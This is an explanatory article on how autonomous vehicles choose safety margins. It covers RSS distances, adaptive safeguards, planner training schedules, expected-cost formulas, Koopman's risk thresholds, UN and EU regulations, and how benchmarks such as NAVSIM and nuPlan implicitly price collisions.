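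Shared plans could also shorten following distances. In the RSS example with two cars at 20 m/s, if the car ahead signals that it is about to brake and this cuts the follower's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds, the minimum distance falls from 40.4 to 31.1 metres.

But a car can change its plan after sending it. In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026), each car transmits its planned path 20 times a second. If a message arrives late, the follower can use the later part of the previous one. The paper notes that replanning or a disturbance can make that plan inaccurate. A follower that has shortened its gap then has less room to correct the error. Most vehicles today also have human drivers, who do not broadcast what they will do in the next few seconds.

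### Safeguards that intervene less

A safeguard that intervenes more selectively can also improve the trade-off between safety and progress. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) designed one in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, it estimates how well the main software would perform by simulating many possible futures up to nine seconds ahead, some with that software in control and some with other manoeuvres. It intervenes only if another manoeuvre looks clearly safer and the gap ahead is shorter than the RSS distance.

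The researchers compared it with a safeguard that prepares for the worst that surrounding drivers could do. Both safeguards could brake and change lanes. Each supervised the same driving software in 15,000 simulated motorway drives of up to 30 seconds among deliberately aggressive drivers.

| Measure | Worst-case safeguard | Adaptive safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 66 | 43 |
| Hard braking per 1,000 km | 95.5 | 3.9 |
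| All interventions per 1,000 km | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| Average speed | 56.2 km/h | 59.3 km/h |

The adaptive safeguard was better than the worst-case one on every measure. The worst-case safeguard rejected nearly all lane changes, because in the worst case another driver could always block them, so it had to brake. The adaptive safeguard escaped by changing lanes about 340 times, compared with about 6 times for the worst-case one.

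When Cao and colleagues allowed only braking and used RSS as the benchmark, collisions fell from 61 to 54, which could be chance, while hard braking fell from 92.6 to 58.3 per 1,000 km. Part of the gains could come from the benchmark settings, since the researchers tested only one setting for each benchmark. The adaptive safeguard also predicted other drivers with the same kind of model that controlled them in the simulation, so real drivers would be harder to predict. The search-and-rescue robot had a similar advantage because it used the simulator's own formula.

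Later safeguards, such as the gatekeeper filter, also try to leave the main planner in control for as long as possible. Guan and Li (2026) argue in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* that blocking a dangerous action is not enough, because the car may still end up in a situation the main planner can't handle.

The method sorts situations by what would happen if the planner stayed in control. If the planner would remain safe indefinitely, the method does not intervene. If the planner would eventually crash but the car could still return to a situation that the planner handles safely, a second neural network corrects the planner's commands until the car gets there. In one simple example, the planner steered well only near the centre of its lane and drifted away elsewhere, so the correction only had to bring the car back to the centre. If the car cannot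 return safely, the method offers no guarantee.

In simulations of 1,708 nuPlan city scenes, the corrections cut safety incidents by 48% and largely preserved driving performance. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the method sorts every situation correctly, but neural networks estimate the boundaries, so the method can still be wrong about whether the car needs correction.

### Progress first, safety second

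For planners that learn by trial and error, the order of training can matter as much as the size of a penalty. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with a rather timid planner trained to imitate human drivers. They trained it further on five different schedules and scored each resulting planner out of 100 on recorded city scenes.

| Training schedule | Avoiding collisions | Progress | Overall score |
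|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 94.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety only | 99.1 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both at once | 98.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Safety, then progress | 98.9 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Progress, then safety | 98.6 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

A planner learns only from the manoeuvres it tries, so if training starts with strict safety rewards, it tries only cautious ones and never learns that some quicker ones are also safe. Some of Hao's robot arms probably failed for this reason. Dimša and colleagues saw the same problem in a learning version of their rescue robot, which became inactive when an early reward scheme penalised it for entering unstable ground or fire.

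In the progress-first schedule, the first stage rewards the overall score, which gives progress a large weight. The planner becomes faster but has more collisions. The second stage gives no planning reward to paths that hit something or leave the road, and rewards other paths for ending near where the human driver did. It also discourages large departures from the behaviour learned in the first stage, so the planner becomes safer without becoming overcautious again.

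Progress-first training beat training on both goals at once on every measure in the table, which is good evidence of a shift in the trade-off. The comparison with safety-first training is less clear, because progress rose by 5.2 points but the shortfall in the collision score grew by about a quarter, from 1.1 to 1.4 points. With a second planner, the new schedule improved the collision score from 98.1 to 98.6 but lowered progress from 86.5 to 85.9. The overall score rose in both cases, but it depends on how the benchmark weighs progress against safety. Neither comparison was made at equal collision rates.

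Some of the safest learned planners are also slow. *ConsistencyPlanner* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest collision rate among the planners it compares on recorded Waymo scenes, at 2.77%, but its car covered only 93.7% of the expected distance. LatentDriver, an earlier planner, collided in 3.17% of scenes and covered 99.6%. The newer planner therefore collided in four fewer scenes per 1,000 but covered about 6% less distance. A third planner, EasyChauffeur-PPO, did worse than LatentDriver on both measures, colliding in 4.72% of scenes and covering 98.3% of the distance.

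The self-revising planner in *CorrectionPlanner* had over 20% fewer collisions than the planners it was compared with, while making similar progress. Slowing down isn't always safer. In one scene, a slow left turn led to a crash, which the revised plan avoided by driving slightly faster.

### When the prediction is wrong

An adaptive margin can be more dangerous than a fixed one if the car underestimates its own uncertainty. If the car in the rain example doesn't detect that rain has made its sensors worse, it keeps the dry-weather margin of 0.3 metres. That is now 0.75 standard deviations, and errors exceed it in the dangerous direction 23% of the time. The fixed margin of 0.88 metres would fail 1.4% of the time.

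Setting a minimum margin reduces this risk. If the margin never falls below 0.6 metres, the failure rate in undetected rain drops from 23% to 7%. The average margin rises from 0.39 to 0.66 metres, but the car can still use the 3.5-metre gap in dry weather.

A minimum margin does not help if the software fails to recognise a hazard. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) tested seven learned planners on recorded driving scenes, before and after editing unusual hazards into the images. The best planner responded appropriately in 21% of cases and the worst in 5%. The planner that changed its path most after the edit was not the safest.

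## How should the size of a margin be chosen?

Better planning shifts the trade-off curve, but an engineer still has to pick a point on it. One way is to assign penalties to collisions and delay, then choose the margin with the lowest expected total penalty.

### The margin with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a car passes a parked van with a margin of m metres. The chance of touching the van is p0 with no margin, and it falls by the same proportion with every further centimetre:

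collision probability = p0 × e^(−m/ℓ)

The length ℓ is the extra margin that cuts the probability to about 37% of its previous value. If a collision costs C and each metre of margin costs k in delay, the expected cost of one pass is

C × p0 × e^(−m/ℓ) + k × m

More margin is worth having as long as it saves more in collisions than it costs in delay. The saving per extra metre is (C × p0/ℓ) × e^(−m/ℓ), which equals k at

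best margin = ℓ × ln(C × p0 / (ℓ × k))

The Laplace errors in the earlier parked-van example follow this pattern exactly. With a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, p0 is 0.5 and ℓ is 0.14 metres. Suppose that scraping the van costs $2,000, that delay costs a cent a second ($36 an hour), and that each extra metre of margin delays the car by 10 seconds because it has to slow down or wait for oncoming traffic. Then k is 10 cents per metre, the best margin is 1.58 metres, and the car touches a van about seven times in a million passes.

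If the van is replaced by a cyclist and a collision costs $1 million, which is 500 times as much, the best margin grows only to 2.46 metres. A tenfold rise in the collision cost C always adds 2.3ℓ to the margin, which is 0.33 metres here, and a tenfold rise in the cost of delay subtracts the same amount.

At the best margin, the expected cost of collisions is always k × ℓ, however expensive each collision is. In the van example, it is 1.4 cents per pass, while the delay costs 16 cents. A smaller margin would cost more overall, even though losing eleven times as much to delay as to collisions can look like excessive caution.

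A margin 0.3 metres too wide adds 1.8 cents to the cost of each pass, while one 0.3 metres too narrow adds 7.4 cents. An engineer who is unsure of the numbers should therefore choose a margin somewhat wider than the formula gives.

The formula assumes that delay rises steadily with the margin, but delay jumps when the margin no longer fits through a gap and the car has to detour or wait. In the 3.5-metre gap of the earlier example, a 2-metre-wide car has at most 0.75 metres on each side. With the same errors, the chance of touching either side is about 0.5%, so if a scrape costs $2,000, driving through costs $10 on average. A three-minute detour costs $1.80, so the car should take the detour. If the only alternative were an hour's wait, which costs $36 at the same rate, the car should drive through.

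### Why the answer depends on rare errors

Suppose instead that the collision probability falls only as a/m, where a is a constant, so that halving the risk requires twice the margin. The best margin is then √(C × a/k), and a tenfold rise in C makes it 3.2 times larger instead of adding a fixed distance.

The two assumptions can agree closely where data are plentiful and differ widely elsewhere. Under the Laplace curve, a car that passes at 0.6 metres has a 0.7% chance of contact. A 1/m curve through the same point gives a best margin of 9.3 metres for the van, compared with 1.58 metres under the Laplace curve. Few streets have room for 9.3 metres, so the car would have to slow down until its errors shrank, or not pass at all.

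A 1/m tail is an extreme case, and sensor noise alone would probably not produce one. But some risks, such as a cyclist swerving or the software failing to detect a van, have little to do with sensor noise and shrink much more slowly as the margin grows.

Measuring the tail directly takes a lot of driving. If a car makes n passes without contact, the 95% upper limit on its collision probability is about 3/n. Confirming the rate of seven in a million would take about 420,000 passes without contact, and the corresponding rate for the cyclist would take about 210 million. The count has to restart after any software update that changes the errors.

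For the same reason, outsiders can't reliably infer from a car's margin how much its maker values safety. In the van example, a company that keeps 1 metre acts as if a scrape cost $33, and one that keeps 1.5 metres acts as if it cost $1,140. A small error in estimating ℓ would change both figures by a factor of several.

### Who bears the risk and who saves the time

The cost formula adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. But a smaller margin shortens the trip, which mostly benefits the passenger, while the cyclist beside the car bears much of the added risk.

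In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman imagines a world in which robotaxi passengers face no risk of death but pedestrians face three times today's risk. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so it would have about 22,600 deaths, just over half the roughly 40,000 that now occur on its roads each year. Total deaths would fall sharply, but people who can't afford robotaxis would be in more danger than before. Koopman expects the public to care how harm is distributed as well as how much there is.

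Others object to weighing injury against delay at all. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that protecting people takes precedence over every other consideration of usefulness. Koopman argues that any weighted total lets one group's interests outweigh another's. He asks how many fire engines a car may block if a rich passenger in a hurry will pay for it.

Koopman proposes setting a threshold for each kind of harm, an approach that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. An autonomous vehicle would have to be no worse on average than comparable human-driven vehicles. It would also have to avoid adding substantial risk for any identifiable group, and obey the rules of the road except where a reasonable driver would depart from them. Good results on one requirement could not make up for failure on another. Koopman sees no reason to hold back a vehicle that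 meets all the requirements until it is perfect.

A threshold on the probability of a collision keeps the margin from depending on how rushed the passenger is. If the car may have at most a one in ten million chance of touching any given person it passes, the errors described earlier require a margin of 2.18 metres, whatever the delay costs. The threshold still implies a price for a collision, because the cost formula gives the same margin when a collision costs $141,000. On a street where delay costs ten times as much, the implied price is $1.4 million. Setting a threshold therefore still involves comparing harm with delay, but it has the advantage that someone other than the person who saves the time can make the comparison, in advance and in public.

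Governments already weigh safety against other benefits. The US Department of Transportation has valued a prevented death at about $13 million when assessing road projects. A reader of Koopman's essay pointed out that a strictly enforced limit of 40 miles per hour on interstate highways would reduce crashes, but society would not accept it. The speed-limit example is a good reply to the claim that nobody may ever weigh injury against time. It doesn't answer the objection about how risks and benefits are distributed, because people who drive on interstates generally share both the risk and the time saved.

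### When delay also injures people

Delay can hurt people too, as the San Francisco Fire Department's complaints about stopped robotaxis showed. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that 11 of the 74 incidents the department reported happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with many emergency calls. None of the incidents definitely injured anyone.

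The delay cost k should therefore include the danger to people waiting for help. It might be 10 cents per metre on a quiet street and far more in front of a fire station. A single margin for the whole city would be too small in one place or too large in the other.

A similar argument applies to whole fleets. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, 2017) compares futures in which the United States introduces autonomous cars at different times.

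| | Early introduction | Delayed introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves modelled 500 futures. Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than introducing them later, in the long run in all of the futures and in the short run in most. In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035.

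The result depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right moment was probably when the cars were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous-vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

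The comparison is about when to introduce the cars, so it supports smaller margins only indirectly. A cautious fleet might get permission to operate sooner because it collides less. Smaller margins would save lives by putting the cars into use sooner only if large margins kept the service from expanding. Waymo suggested roughly that they did when it made its cars more assertive.

Koopman adds that deaths per mile are an incomplete measure, because cheap robotaxis could increase driving and draw passengers from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. If autonomous cars were 20% safer per mile but people travelled 30% more miles by car, deaths would rise by 4%.

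### What regulators decide

Regulators sometimes set a margin in figures. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's involvement, on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The version in force since January 2023 allows them to operate at up to 130 km/h, with these minimum gaps up to 60 km/h:

| Speed | Car: headway | Car: distance | Lorry or bus: headway | Lorry or bus: distance |
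|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 1.2 s | 2.4 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 1.6 s | 8.9 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 2.0 s | 22.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 2.4 s | 40.0 m |

The required headway rises with speed, as it does under RSS. With the braking and reaction values of the first RSS example, RSS would require 6.5 metres at 20 km/h and 30 metres at 60 km/h, so the two rules require nearly the same distance at low speed. Above 60 km/h, the regulation leaves the headway to each country's traffic rules.

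Regulation 157 also fixes which cut-ins the system must handle. If a slower vehicle moves in ahead and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the TTC exceeds

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres, the distance needed to react in 0.35 seconds and then brake at 6 m/s². The regulation thus assumes a certain level of skill and does not require the system to avoid a collision when a vehicle cuts in closer than that. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* discusses models that separate preventable from unpreventable collisions in this way.

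Regulation 157 also protects the traffic behind the car. After another vehicle cuts in, the car must restore its gap at the next opportunity, but without harsh braking, so that it doesn't disrupt the flow of traffic. When it changes lanes, it must not normally force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². The UN's vehicle forum adopted a supplement in June 2025, but the summary of it on GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules, covers lane changes and system status, not following distances.

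The newer UN rules, for vehicles that do all the driving themselves, contain far fewer numbers. The forum adopted them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two is a global technical regulation, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law. The other is a draft UN regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and it is not yet in force. Governments have six months to object under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, and the draft fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

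According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the global text requires that the vehicle's driving not cause a collision but sets no numerical performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

The standard for comparison is a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver is presumably better than average, since UDV found many people following closely on German motorways. But proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers explain how they determine what such a driver would do, without favouring any one method. Two manufacturers could therefore justify quite different margins under the same rule. Consumer Reports (2026) told the US regulator that the comparison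 is not enough without objective criteria for judging it.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase. It requires the government to write safety principles under which autonomous vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The EU's standard for fully automated vehicles appears to be lower. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable conditions. Because this definition combines the risk to occupants and other road users, it could arguably allow the shift of risk onto pedestrians that Koopman describes.

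IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but leaves others to choose the values. As the RSS examples showed, those values can change the required distance by more than half.

Rules against obstructing traffic limit how large the margin can be. California's vehicle code forbids driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic, unless safety requires it. The new UN rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance that the UK proposed in April 2026, under which ordinary interactions, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn across traffic, don't count as unreasonable disruption. Neither rule sets a time after which waiting becomes unreasonable. The manufacturer chooses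 a margin between the required minimum and this vague maximum, or the driver does where the car offers driving profiles.

### How benchmarks set the price

Researchers often tune a planner until it scores well on a benchmark, so the scoring formula sets the price of a collision. NAVSIM, which Daniel Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores a planned path over four seconds of a recorded city scene:

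score = collision factor × road factor × (5 × TTC + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

The collision factor is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and 1 otherwise. The road factor is 0 if the car leaves the road. The TTC and comfort terms are either 0 or 1. Progress is the distance covered as a share of an estimated safe maximum.

In an otherwise perfect scene, a collision with another road user lowers the score from 1 to 0, while making no progress for four seconds lowers it by 5/12. One collision therefore counts as much as 12/5 × 4 = 9.6 seconds of delay. nuPlan uses a similar formula, but progress has a weight of 5 out of 16 and each scene lasts 15 seconds, so a collision counts as much as 48 seconds of small delays.

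The table shows the margins these prices would give in the parked-van example if a planner had no other reason to keep its distance.

| Source of the price | Delay worth one collision | Best margin | Contacts per 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | 9.6 s | 0.17 m | 147 |
| nuPlan | 48 s | 0.40 m | 29 |
| $2,000 scrape, $36 an hour | 200,000 s (56 hours) | 1.58 m | 0.007 |

The comparison exaggerates how little weight the benchmarks give to safety. Both also penalise a short time to collision, and NAVSIM penalises it as much as making no progress. NAVSIM also leaves out easy scenes, so it doesn't count the time a slow car loses there. If only one scene in 100 were difficult and the car lost the same amount of time in every scene, a collision would count as much as 16 minutes of delay, which is still far less than 56 hours.

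A car can get a higher CARLA driving score by colliding than by waiting. If each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, a car stuck behind an obstacle halfway along its route scores 50% if it waits and 60% if it hits the obstacle and then finishes.

These weights matter most when a planner learns directly from the score, as in the first stage of Ye and colleagues' progress-first training, which made their planner faster but less safe.

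NAVSIM's collision factor resembles one of Koopman's thresholds, because no amount of progress within a scene can make up for a crash with another road user. But the benchmark averages scores over thousands of scenes, so a planner can make up for a crash in one scene by driving faster in others. A benchmark could avoid this by setting a maximum collision rate, excluding planners that exceed it, and ranking the rest by progress. Its designers would then have to defend the maximum openly, whereas a trade-off between collisions and progress that is implicit in the weights is easy to overlook.
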